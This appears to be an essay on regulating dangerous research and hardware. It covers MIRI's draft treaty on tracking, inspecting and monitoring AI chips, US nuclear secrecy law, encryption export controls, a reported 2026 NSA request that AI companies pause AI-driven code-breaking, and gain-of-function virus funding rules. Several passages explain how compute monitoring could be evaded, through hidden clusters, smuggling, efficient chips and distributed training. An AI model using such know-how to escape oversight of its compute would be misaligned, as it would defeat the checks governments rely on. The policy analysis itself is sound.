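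For small clusters, officials would have to rely on mandatory reporting and sales records. They could also offer to buy chips, pay informers or pose as black-market dealers. Smuggled chips are especially hard to find because nobody has an honest record of who bought them, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. They call enforcing the 16-chip limit "likely to be challenging", and MIRI writes that a cluster of that size "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

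That admission weakens the scheme less than it might seem, because a hidden cluster of 20 or 30 H100s would still need more than a year to complete a 10²⁴ run. Hidden clusters of several thousand are the serious danger, but they are much easier to find. A limit of 16 gives officials a reason to act well before anyone reaches that size. But it also makes many people lawbreakers whom officials will never catch, which could lead owners to take the rules less seriously.

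### Following new chips from the factory

Article VI would require every new AI chip to be tracked from the factory until it is installed in a declared cluster. Monitoring would begin where the processors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are made, and continue through testing, packaging and assembly. Factories that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips until monitoring was possible.

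Sales of AI chips between member countries would normally get approval. Sales of the machines that make chips would need the consent of the whole council, because a country could join, build factories and then leave. Chips typically become outdated within a few years, but a factory could supply a country's AI programme for much longer.

Countries outside the treaty would face a presumption of denial for both. They would also need permission to buy non-AI chips made with a 28-nanometre or more advanced process. That is an old standard, so the rule would cover the processors in phones and laptops. The ban isn't narrow for those countries, and the drafters say they want membership to be attractive. Companies outside the treaty could still rent AI chips in member countries, under the same monitoring as everyone else, unless the members decided to end that too.

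A simpler plan would be to stop making AI chips, or even to destroy the existing ones. Governments would then worry less about chips disappearing between the factory and the data centre. The plan would also slow down any country that broke the treaty, which might otherwise be able to move quickly towards ASI. Without chips or factories, it might need a decade or more to build them, and other countries could see it happening.

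Scher and colleagues rejected this because the world would lose the benefits of running existing AI, and inspectors would still have to check that factories weren't secretly making AI chips. They think monitoring can work well enough for the world to keep those benefits. As a compromise, the council could cap the number of AI chips the world makes each year, so that countries could replace old ones but not build up a stockpile.

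### Watching what the chips do

Once the chips are in declared facilities, inspectors have to check that nobody is using them for prohibited training. One way is to limit how fast the chips can communicate, because training a large model requires much more communication between chips than running one. Scher and colleagues say that with the methods of 2025, inspectors could connect the chips with slow cables, leaving them able to run models but not to train large ones.

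Operators would also have to declare what their chips are doing. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared jobs to see whether the results match. They could compare the declarations with the building's electricity use and heat, and cameras would show whether anyone had opened the machines. If no method gave enough confidence, the operator would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off.

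All this requires people on site, at least at first. Chips could eventually report their own use remotely, but Scher and colleagues expect it to take two to five more years to develop versions that can resist a determined government. Other industries already have resident inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two at each commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses can't operate without a government inspector present.

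Military data centres would be the hardest to inspect and the most likely places for a secret AI project. Some have far more computing capacity than 16 H100s but have nothing to do with AI, and no army wants a rival's officials inside. The draft allows more automated checks and less access at sensitive sites. The paper acknowledges that countries may think different rules for different buildings are unfair.

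If a country violated the treaty, the others could start with sanctions and escalate to cyberattacks or, in an emergency, a limited military strike on the facility. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but during that year it would have to help make its AI chips unusable for building ASI.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) disputes the view, held by some, that any registration and inspection of AI chips amounts to a surveillance state. It defends a rival proposal called Plan A, in which the United States and China would let AI advance slowly under a shared limit. It compares chip controls to American rules on drugs such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register and submit to inspections. Those rules annoy doctors and patients but haven't led to a dictatorship. The post estimates that chip regulation is now stricter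 than regulation in about half of American industries, and that Plan A would raise this to about 95%.

The comparison works fairly well for factories and large data centres. It works less well for the MIRI draft than for Plan A, because the draft's 16-chip limit covers university departments and small companies, and finding hidden clusters requires informers and undercover purchases. American drug enforcement also uses those methods, and Astral Codex Ten itself lists no-knock raids among the side effects of banning cocaine.

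### Hardware changes that would defeat the limits

The treaty depends on governments being able to find most AI chips, and Barnett describes several ways they could lose that ability. One is smuggling. Another is legal sales to many small owners, since a few giant data centres are much easier to inspect than thousands of offices. Governments that expect a ban might also stockpile chips in advance to keep some computing outside it.

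The number of missing chips matters more than their share of the total. If a country had five million H100-equivalents and registered 99% of them, the 50,000 left unregistered would be enough to train a leading model. Barnett points out that AI chips are still concentrated in relatively few large data centres, but the number in smaller countries is growing quickly. He thinks a wide spread of chips might be impossible to reverse. Chips in a few secret government sites would be easier to recover if the government changed its mind.

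New factories are another risk. If many more countries could make AI chips, or somebody invented a way to make them without today's enormous plants, inspectors would have too many places to watch. Barnett considers such an invention unlikely in the near term, because new manufacturing methods have historically taken decades to mature. MIRI expects the chips in countries outside the treaty to wear out and become outdated, but warns that smaller clusters will become dangerous if those countries keep designing better hardware. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents adjusts for faster chips because it counts computing capacity, not the number of chips. But more efficient chips need less power and space to provide the same capacity, which makes it easier to hide.

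Ordinary computers could become a problem too. Plan A estimates that training one leading model would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which nobody could gather secretly. If production of consumer hardware were on course to double, Plan A would consider capping it or redesigning the chips so that they can't train AI. Astral Codex Ten expects that point to come in the mid-2030s at current growth rates. The issue would probably arise sooner under the MIRI draft, because its limit on training is much lower. Barnett warns that advances in training a model across many small sites would make a limit on the size of each site less useful.

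Monitoring could fail even if governments find every chip, because operators might learn to fool it. Barnett considers this problem reversible. Governments could switch to more intrusive checks or turn the chips off, although turning them off would end the economic benefit of running existing AI. The agreement could break down even if one side merely suspects that the other can fool the monitors.

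Barnett proposes remedies that governments could adopt now, without deciding on a ban. They could require new AI chips to work only if their location is verified, and keep chipmaking equipment out of countries that are unlikely to accept inspections later. They could also discourage direct sales to small buyers and have them rent computing from large data centres instead. This last idea conflicts with recent American policy, which treats renting as a loophole because the US government wants to limit how much computing Chinese companies get, wherever the chips are. Barnett cares more about whether inspectors could find the chips in a few years, and 2,000 H100s in one rented hall would be easier to find than ten in each of 200 places.

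## Restrictions on nuclear and cryptography research

The MIRI treaty would also ban some AI research, and its drafters cite American restrictions on nuclear and cryptographic knowledge as precedents. Knowledge is harder to control than chips because people can discover it independently and copy it easily. The US government has mostly tried to stop people from sharing dangerous knowledge, and has rarely forbidden them to acquire it. Even restrictions on sharing can conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

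### Restricted Data

A year after the bombing of Hiroshima, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It put a civilian Atomic Energy Commission in charge of nuclear materials and made nearly all data about them secret. Congress rewrote the Act in 1954 so that private companies could build nuclear power stations, but it kept the secrecy. Under the 1954 Act, "Restricted Data" means all data concerning:

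- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
- the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium
- the use of that material to produce energy

Data that officials have declassified falls outside the definition.

Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists until officials release it, so lawyers call it "born secret", whereas ordinary government information becomes secret only when an official decides it needs protection. The definition doesn't mention who produced the data, so a physicist who works out a bomb design at home from library books has apparently created Restricted Data, even if she has never worked for the government. The Department of Energy, which now runs the system, has rules for such "privately generated" data. The argument for including it is that an outsider's design could help a foreign weapons programme as much as a stolen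 one.

Under the Atomic Energy Act, a physicist can think of a bomb design and draw it without committing a crime. Someone who communicates Restricted Data intending to harm the United States or help a foreign country can be imprisoned for up to life. Someone who doesn't intend this but has reason to believe it will happen can get up to ten years. The government can also ask a court to block a disclosure in advance. Other parts of the Act forbid private citizens to make atomic weapons and require a licence to hold special nuclear material.

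Read literally, the third item in the definition covers a textbook's explanation of how a reactor works. Such textbooks are legal because officials have declassified a great deal since the 1940s. New discoveries are secret automatically, so Congress didn't have to predict which ones would be dangerous. But a researcher can't tell from the Act what is still secret, and some of the officials' detailed guides to what is secret are also classified.

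The commission used its powers against the press early on. In 1950 it objected to a *Scientific American* article about the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine cut the disputed passages, and 3,000 copies that it had already printed were burned.

### United States v. The Progressive

*The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, didn't back down so easily. In 1979 it planned to print an article by the freelance journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland, who had no security clearance, had pieced the design together from published material, interviews and visits to weapons plants. He wanted to show that official secrecy mostly kept the public out of the debate. The government sued to stop publication, arguing that the article contained Restricted Data regardless of where he had found the information.

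American courts are very hostile to "prior restraint", an order that stops publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Judge Robert Warren reasoned that Morland's case was different because the article contained technical information about a weapon rather than history, and because Congress had passed a law that specifically allowed an injunction. He doubted that anyone could build a bomb from the article alone, but thought it might help a medium-sized country get one faster. A mistake in the magazine's favour, he wrote, "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". In March he ordered the magazine not to publish.

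Similar information became public anyway. In May a researcher found a report with sensitive weapons data on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, where officials had put it by mistake. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter in which Charles Hansen, a programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, described much of the same design. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue.

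An appeals court heard arguments days before Hansen's letter appeared, then dismissed the case without deciding the constitutional question. The case left only one trial judge's preliminary order, which binds no other court. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the government can keep a private citizen's own ideas secret. Warren's order shows that a judge may stop publication when the feared harm is severe enough, but it protected the design for only about six months.

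### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the State Department kept most encryption software on its Munitions List, along with tanks and missiles, so exporters needed an arms licence. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's own communications, advised on which exports to allow. In 1992 it agreed to loosen the export rules for mass-market programs that used certain ciphers with keys of up to 40 bits.

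Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that tried about 90 billion keys per second. At that speed, trying every key would take:

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10²⁰ years |

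Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, gave Americans a version with 128-bit keys and foreigners one with 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French researcher broke a message from the 40-bit version in eight days, using about 120 ordinary workstations and a few larger machines. A key-length limit is easy to check, like a limit on TPP, but this one left American companies selling weak encryption to foreign customers who could get strong encryption elsewhere.

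In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which contained pages of encryption programs, but required a licence for a floppy disk with the same programs on it. Officials regarded the disk as a working tool, although anyone with the book could type the programs in.

The government loosened the limits in stages. In late 1996 President Bill Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list, and companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for police to recover the keys. Officials dropped that condition for 56-bit products in 1998. In January 2000 they allowed exports with keys of any length to most buyers after a technical review, and let people post freely available source code online if they sent the government the web address.

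### Bernstein, Junger and code as speech

Two academics had challenged the rules in court by then. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence. Officials told him he needed one for the program and, at first, even for the paper describing it.

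In *Bernstein v. United States*, a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for Bernstein in May 1999 by two votes to one. The majority treated source code as speech because programmers read and write programs in it. They found the licensing system was a prior restraint with too few safeguards. Officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and their decisions got no meaningful review in court. The court withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government issued the 2000 rules before the rehearing. A later round of the lawsuit ended in 2003 without a final ruling on the old rules.

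Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on the web for a course on computers and the law. Officials let him export a printed textbook chapter containing code but not an electronic copy. The trial judge ruled against him because he considered source code mainly functional. In April 2000, the appeals court in *Junger v. Daley* held that the First Amendment protects source code and sent the case back for the trial judge to consider the new export rules.

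*Junger* is the firmer precedent, but it protects researchers less than people often suppose. The judges accepted that code is functional as well as expressive, and that the government can therefore regulate it if the regulation serves a substantial interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Neither case prevents a well-drafted restriction on software.

### Published work, fundamental research and foreign colleagues

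The Commerce Department's export rules mostly avoid this dispute by exempting public knowledge. Unclassified technology that anyone can get without restrictions, for example from a library, an open conference or a public website, counts as "published" and falls outside the rules. Encryption software is a partial exception, which is why the 2000 rules required the web address.

A second exclusion covers "fundamental research", meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which the researchers haven't accepted secrecy for commercial or national security reasons. It goes back to a 1985 directive from President Ronald Reagan to classify research results that need control and leave others unrestricted as far as possible. Both company and university research can qualify. Work loses the exclusion if a sponsor can veto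 publication, but a sponsor may check a draft for trade secrets or patentable ideas. The exclusion covers only information, so a professor who publishes everything still needs a licence to ship a restricted chip to Beijing.

This gives researchers an odd incentive to publish dangerous results, because the export rules don't cover results they plan to publish but may cover those they keep secret. If the rules do apply, whether a researcher needs a licence depends on the technology and who receives it.

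Under the "deemed export" rule, sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreigner counts as exporting it to that person's country, even if that person is in the United States. If an Ohio factory shows an Indian engineer on a work visa how to make a controlled turbine part, it has exported the method to India. Permanent residents and refugees don't count as foreigners for this purpose. Someone with several citizenships counts as a citizen of the most recent one, so a Chinese-born engineer who has become Canadian counts as Canadian.

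Prosecutors enforce restrictions of this kind. John Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, received a four-year prison sentence for offences that included giving Chinese and Iranian graduate students access to data from an Air Force drone project. He was convicted under similar rules for military technology, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2011.

### The NSA's request to AI companies

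In 2026 the NSA went further and tried to slow the research itself. AI models had become good enough at mathematics to find weaknesses in ciphers. In July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use, but later findings by Anthropic and OpenAI concerned ciphers that protect the internet.

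*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that those two companies and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they hadn't cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

The NSA's request is known only from anonymous sources. The agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with it, according to the *New York Times* account summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

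Reports conflict on what the companies did next. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) cites Reuters' sources as saying that Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October and that Google's work had nearly stopped in November. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had paused. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that OpenAI research chief Mark Chen told staff to stop using the company's models on mathematics that might break cryptography. But Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* notes that OpenAI didn't end the work entirely and reportedly moved it to a "need to know" basis.

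The companies' public commitments are narrower. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their strongest models and decided not to publish their methods. They said they were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They promised to move their own systems in the first half of 2027 to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. They neither announced nor denied a pause.

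They defended testing their models, writing that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) took this as apparent confirmation that the tests continue. Continued testing could still be consistent with the reported request, since a small team working with the NSA would also run tests.

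The boundaries of the work are also unclear. On November 30, during its reported holding pattern, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some post-quantum ciphers. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) reports that Anthropic had first shown the findings privately to several cryptographers. A review group found no practical break in current standards. Lattices were among the subjects that Chen had told OpenAI's staff to avoid.

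### Goldwasser's argument

The companies' statement cited Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports closer coordination with security agencies and careful disclosure of findings that threaten systems in use. But she distinguishes careful disclosure from slowing discovery itself. People trust a cipher because experts have spent years openly trying to break it and failed. She also argues that no one can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field.

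Her case is strongest where defenders can act on a warning. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, moved its deadline for switching to new ciphers from 2029 to 2027 because of the new information, according to WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. But the official British and American target is the start of 2031. The NSA says adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later, and new ciphers can't protect data they have already copied.

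Whether a pause helps depends largely on how far behind the adversaries are. If Chinese laboratories are about to find the same weaknesses, a pause mainly makes defenders lose time. If they are years behind and their best chance is to steal the results, not producing those results could help. Outsiders can't judge which case applies while the findings are secret.

### Could the NSA make it compulsory?

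The NSA is considering stricter rules, according to the Reuters report that Faisal summarises. People doing sensitive code-breaking work in the AI industry would need security clearances, the agency would see significant findings first, and commercial users of AI would be less able to search for weaknesses in encryption. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

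The NSA has already tried voluntary review of cryptography papers, which a committee of academics and officials recommended in 1981. The agency could suggest changes before publication but couldn't require them. Clearances would give the government more power because people who get them usually sign secrecy agreements, and it is much easier to enforce an agreement than to silence someone who never signed one. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's book profits because he had broken a promise to submit his writing for review.

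A government request can also be coercive. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled that a Rhode Island commission couldn't suppress books by sending distributors official notices that hinted at prosecution. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased AI models. A company that needs the government's goodwill for its next model may find it hard to refuse the NSA, though a court would want evidence of an actual threat.

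### Doing, publishing and sharing

Publishing is the easiest of the three acts to define, because a paper is either public or not, while it is often unclear when someone has begun forbidden research. RSA, a common form of encryption, relies on the difficulty of splitting a huge number into its prime factors, so a study of prime numbers might unintentionally turn into an attack on RSA. Chen tells his staff to avoid mathematics that "might" break cryptography, so they have to guess what that covers. A ban on publishing also has to define the dangerous subject, but officials can judge a finished result.

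Officials can detect publication easily, but usually too late, and a single leak can defeat the restriction, as Hansen's letter did. Research on paper is almost impossible to police, but research that needs thousands of AI chips is easier to police because few companies can do it and inspectors can find the machines. The NSA could approach the main American companies privately, but it can't approach everyone who downloads an open model, and in time such models may be able to find the same weaknesses.

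Restrictions on sharing fall in between, though for ordinary technical knowledge they are probably the easiest to enforce. Nobody can monitor every conversation, but companies and universities know their employees' nationalities, control access to files and have a lot to lose from a conviction.

A restriction on sharing knowledge with particular foreign recipients is the easiest kind to defend in court. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training foreign terrorist groups, even in peaceful uses of international law, partly because Americans remained free to speak independently. Export rules similarly leave people free to publish. A ban on publishing is the hardest to defend, especially against someone who never had access to secrets.

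The law on doing research is less settled. The Supreme Court has never squarely recognised a right to experiment, and governments routinely regulate dangerous materials and equipment. But in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Court wrote that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech". A judge would probably accept a limit on large training runs more readily than a ban on working out a better training method at a whiteboard. Grant conditions, which the government has used for virus research, avoid part of the constitutional problem because a researcher can turn down the money.

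Like limits on who can buy chips, limits on sharing research do little to prevent dangerous work in the United States, since an American company can keep doing it with its own cleared staff.

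## Restrictions on gain-of-function virus research

The US government has tried to stop some virus experiments. Officials choose which ones to stop by predicting their results. A ban on AI research would probably require similar predictions. Officials enforce the virus restrictions mainly by withholding grants.

In gain-of-function research, as the U.S. Government (2014) uses the term, scientists modify a virus or other biological agent to give it a new ability or improve an existing one. Some of these experiments make a virus more contagious or more harmful, often to find out whether the same change could happen in nature.

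### The 2014 pause

The dispute reached a critical point in 2012, when teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin published experiments on H5N1 bird flu. Critics feared that the modified viruses might spread between people. In 2014, US government laboratories had accidents with anthrax and bird flu.

On October 17, 2014, the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for projects that "may be reasonably anticipated to confer attributes to influenza, MERS, or SARS viruses" if the viruses would then have "enhanced pathogenicity and/or transmissibility in mammals via the respiratory route". Pathogenicity is the ability to cause disease. The MERS and SARS viruses are coronaviruses that cause severe respiratory illness.

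An official could find the name of the virus in a grant application, but had to predict the results of the research to apply the rest of the definition. Scientists could still study natural samples unless the tests were likely to make a virus more dangerous. The head of a funding agency could exempt research that was "urgently necessary" to protect public health or national security.

Officially, the government only asked scientists who already had grants, or who had no federal money, to stop voluntarily. But according to KPBS's *NIH Allows Restart Of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned* (2014), Fouchier said the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, had sent him stop-work orders.

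That November, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a federal advisory panel, heard how NIH was applying the definition. According to NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2014), NIH staff reviewed projects one by one, using the results of earlier studies to predict what each would produce. The NIH director made the final decision. The pause covered all influenza viruses, not just the most dangerous strains, and NIH had to write to researchers to explain that it hadn't meant to stop routine disease surveillance.

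The Department of Agriculture decided that the pause did not apply to its research on highly pathogenic bird flu, even though worries about bird flu were a major reason for the policy. Its scientists worked with poultry, and the definition covered only mammals.

The word "mammals" also covered some experiments that worried almost nobody. MERS doesn't make ordinary mice ill, so scientists were adapting the virus to mice so that they could test vaccines and drugs in the animals. In a report by WFDD, a public radio station, the coronavirus researcher Ralph Baric said the adaptation probably made the virus more dangerous to mice.

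Coronavirus researchers argued at a public meeting in December that their changes to the virus would probably make it more dangerous only to mice. Thomas Inglesby, a prominent critic of the bird flu experiments, agreed that the coronavirus work should resume. The next day, NIH began telling researchers they could continue. It exempted all five MERS mouse studies and two flu studies, according to KRCU Public Radio (2014).

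NIH had expected the pause to affect about 18 projects. Its director, Francis Collins, said in Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* that the final count was 21, and that NIH eventually funded 10 of them through exemptions. Even a definition limited to three kinds of virus stopped a lot of work that officials later considered safe enough or useful enough to continue.

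### The 2017 framework and the 2024 policy

Officials had planned to finish a new policy in less than a year, but it took more than three. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause on December 19, 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services published a framework for reviewing such projects.

The framework applied to "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens" rather than to a list of viruses. These were germs likely to be highly transmissible and highly virulent, whose transmissibility or virulence scientists had increased. BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017) explains that an independent panel would assess a proposal's safety, ethics, risks and benefits before the department considered it. Reviewers also asked whether the germ could plausibly cause a human pandemic and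 whether a safer experiment could answer the same question equally well.

Collins called the framework a way of "regularizing the process" and not a particularly significant change. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, objected that it didn't explicitly require the benefits to outweigh the risks. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, saw a loophole in the question about safer experiments. A scientist who wants to learn whether a natural flu strain could evolve to become highly contagious can truthfully answer that no safer experiment exists, because only a dangerous one can show this.

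In 2024 the White House science office combined, in one policy, the review of enhanced pandemic pathogens and the review of "dual use research of concern", or research whose results somebody could misuse. The policy relied mainly on lists of pathogens and types of experiment. It was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, and universities and other institutions had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

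### The 2025 executive order

One day before that date, President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which gave the science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The order required agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime.

The order covers work on any infectious agent or toxin that could have "significant societal consequences" and that seeks or achieves at least one of seven outcomes:

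- making the agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it
- making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

The order dropped the phrase "reasonably anticipated". Read literally, its "seek or achieve" wording doesn't cover an experiment with a foreseeable but unwanted dangerous result until that result appears. In every other way, the order was much broader than the 2014 pause.

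In June 2025, NIH announced that it wouldn't accept requests for exceptions (NIH, 2025). It also gave grant holders less than two weeks to check their work, including unfunded collaborations, for anything NIH had missed.

### Which projects belonged

NIH suspended more than 40 awards, and at least 22 of them concerned tuberculosis, according to the Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on the disease. In a letter to the White House, NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, flagged another 172 for possible suspension. The combined total is about ten times the number stopped by the 2014 pause, but it includes projects that NIH had only flagged.

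The Treatment Action Group described the suspended tuberculosis projects as basic studies of the bacterium. The order never mentions tuberculosis, but it covers work that makes a germ resistant to treatment, which may be why some of these studies were suspended.

NIH staff had also disagreed about what to put on the list. Scientists at NIH's infectious disease institute identified projects that might meet the definition, then assessed them and removed some. NIH's leadership called that assessment inappropriate in a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. Memoli ordered the staff to submit the full list for a temporary pause. He apparently wanted to stop any project that might qualify and examine it afterwards. The staff had predicted each project's results before deciding, roughly as NIH did in 2014.

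### The July 2026 ban

The replacement policy was due by September 2, 2025, but the government didn't release it until July 28, 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and creates a separate category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which agencies can fund after an outside review.

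The definitions have changed like this:

| Year | What the scientist works on | Result that matters | Link between project and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Influenza, MERS and SARS viruses | More harmful or contagious in mammals | "Reasonably anticipated" |
| 2017 | Any potential pandemic pathogen | More virulent or contagious | Proposal to create, transfer or use the enhanced germ |
| 2025 | Any infectious agent or toxin | Any of seven outcomes | Seeks or achieves it |
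| 2026 | Any biological agent | The same seven, slightly widened | Seeks it, achieves it or has a "substantial risk" of achieving it |

The 2026 version also covers making animals or plants more susceptible and creating mirror organisms. These are hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. It also bans funding for all life sciences research in "countries of concern", even if the research is harmless. That rule is far easier to apply because an official only has to know where the laboratory is.

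The projects that NIH had flagged stay paused after the policy's release until agencies have issued guidance and the new review body exists, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy set deadlines of October 18, 2026, for the review body and November 17, 2026, for guidance to institutions, but elsewhere it gives agencies until January 16, 2027, to issue their own guidance. Universities have until the same January date to set up review committees. A delay by the agencies therefore prolongs the suspension.

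### Predicting the result

A project is banned if it has a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome, but only needs review if it has the "potential" for one. The U.S. Government defines "potential" as a "non-trivial likelihood", as judged by relevant experts, which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The government doesn't define "substantial risk". A reviewer who estimates a 10% chance that a virus will become more contagious could reasonably put the project in either category.

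Earlier experiments are more useful for predicting results with familiar viruses than with new ones, and scientists often do an experiment because they don't know what will happen. During the 2014 pause, Fouchier predicted that any attempt to put numbers on the risks and benefits would still end in "a judgment call by someone, somewhere".

The listed outcomes alone don't exclude much research. A bacteriophage, a virus that infects bacteria, seems to count as a biological agent because it harms a living organism. Changing which bacteria it attacks alters its "host range", one of the seven outcomes. Such a project would usually fall outside the ban only because nobody expects it to have "significant negative societal consequences". The policy's examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and trade losses in an important farm product. So a reviewer has to predict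 what the experiment will produce and then how that product might affect society.

The policy opens by stating that some research should not happen "in any circumstance", but a footnote tells reviewers to weigh the value of work that contributes to vaccines and treatments. It isn't clear how much the footnote helps a vaccine developer who needs a more harmful strain for testing.

### Who decides

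The lead scientist first decides whether the project might fall into the banned category, and must confirm the decision in writing before applying for funding. If it might, a committee of at least five experts at the scientist's institution helps assess the risks and write a plan to keep the work out of that category. The funding agency checks the answers. A single government-wide body then reviews the "potential" cases and should make a recommendation within 90 days. It can also audit up to a quarter of the proposals where the scientist answered "no".

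A scientist who wants a grant has a reason to answer "no", but if that answer is false, the scientist's institution can lose its current funding and up to five years of eligibility. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* (2026) warns that a false answer could also lead to claims under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. University administrators will probably send doubtful cases for review, which protects them but could leave the review body with many projects that don't need review.

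Reviewers can also be too lenient. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, a report by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, describes an NIH committee's 2016 review of proposed coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. According to the group, members had concerns but relied on assumptions and let the work proceed without deeper checks. The pause already covered SARS viruses, so if this account is right, a longer list of viruses wouldn't have fixed the problem.

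RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt objective, defined criteria that experts or AI systems could use in their reviews. Such criteria should make decisions more consistent. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky has instead proposed an independent agency to review risky projects before any federal department funds them, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*.

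### Unexpected results

Scientists have to keep checking their projects after they receive funding. If a project starts to look like dangerous gain-of-function research, the lead scientist must halt it immediately and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours, even if the review body approved the original plan.

The policy allows penalties for failing to "recognize and report" an unexpected result, so a scientist could be punished for misreading the data as well as for hiding it. That encourages caution, but it might also lead some people not to run the test that would reveal a problem.

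Stopping at that point prevents further experiments, but the modified virus already exists and the team knows how to make it. The policy mostly leaves publication decisions to journals, and encourages them to consider reviewing such papers more strictly. It also allows grants to require precautions about sharing information.

### Research without federal money

In 2014 officials could only ask privately funded scientists to join the pause. Lipsitch wanted the restrictions to cover privately funded research, but the 2017 framework governed only federal funding decisions. Trump's order called for a strategy within 180 days on research without federal funding, along with proposals for any new laws the strategy needed. According to the 2026 policy, stopping all such research still requires action by Congress.

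A federal grant gives the government some influence over a university's other research. Any institution that receives federal life sciences money must check all its life sciences research against the definitions, and must report potential or dangerous gain-of-function work to its main federal funder each year, even if a company or charity pays for the work. This could matter a good deal at a large university with hundreds of grants. The government only strongly encourages private laboratories with no federal money to follow similar procedures, and warns that ignoring them may affect future funding.

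Most computer work is also outside the ban. Scientists can use software to design a new virus unless a country or organisation of concern takes part. If the design meets the definition, they can't use federal money to make the virus. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor how AI is changing biology.

### Too broad or too narrow

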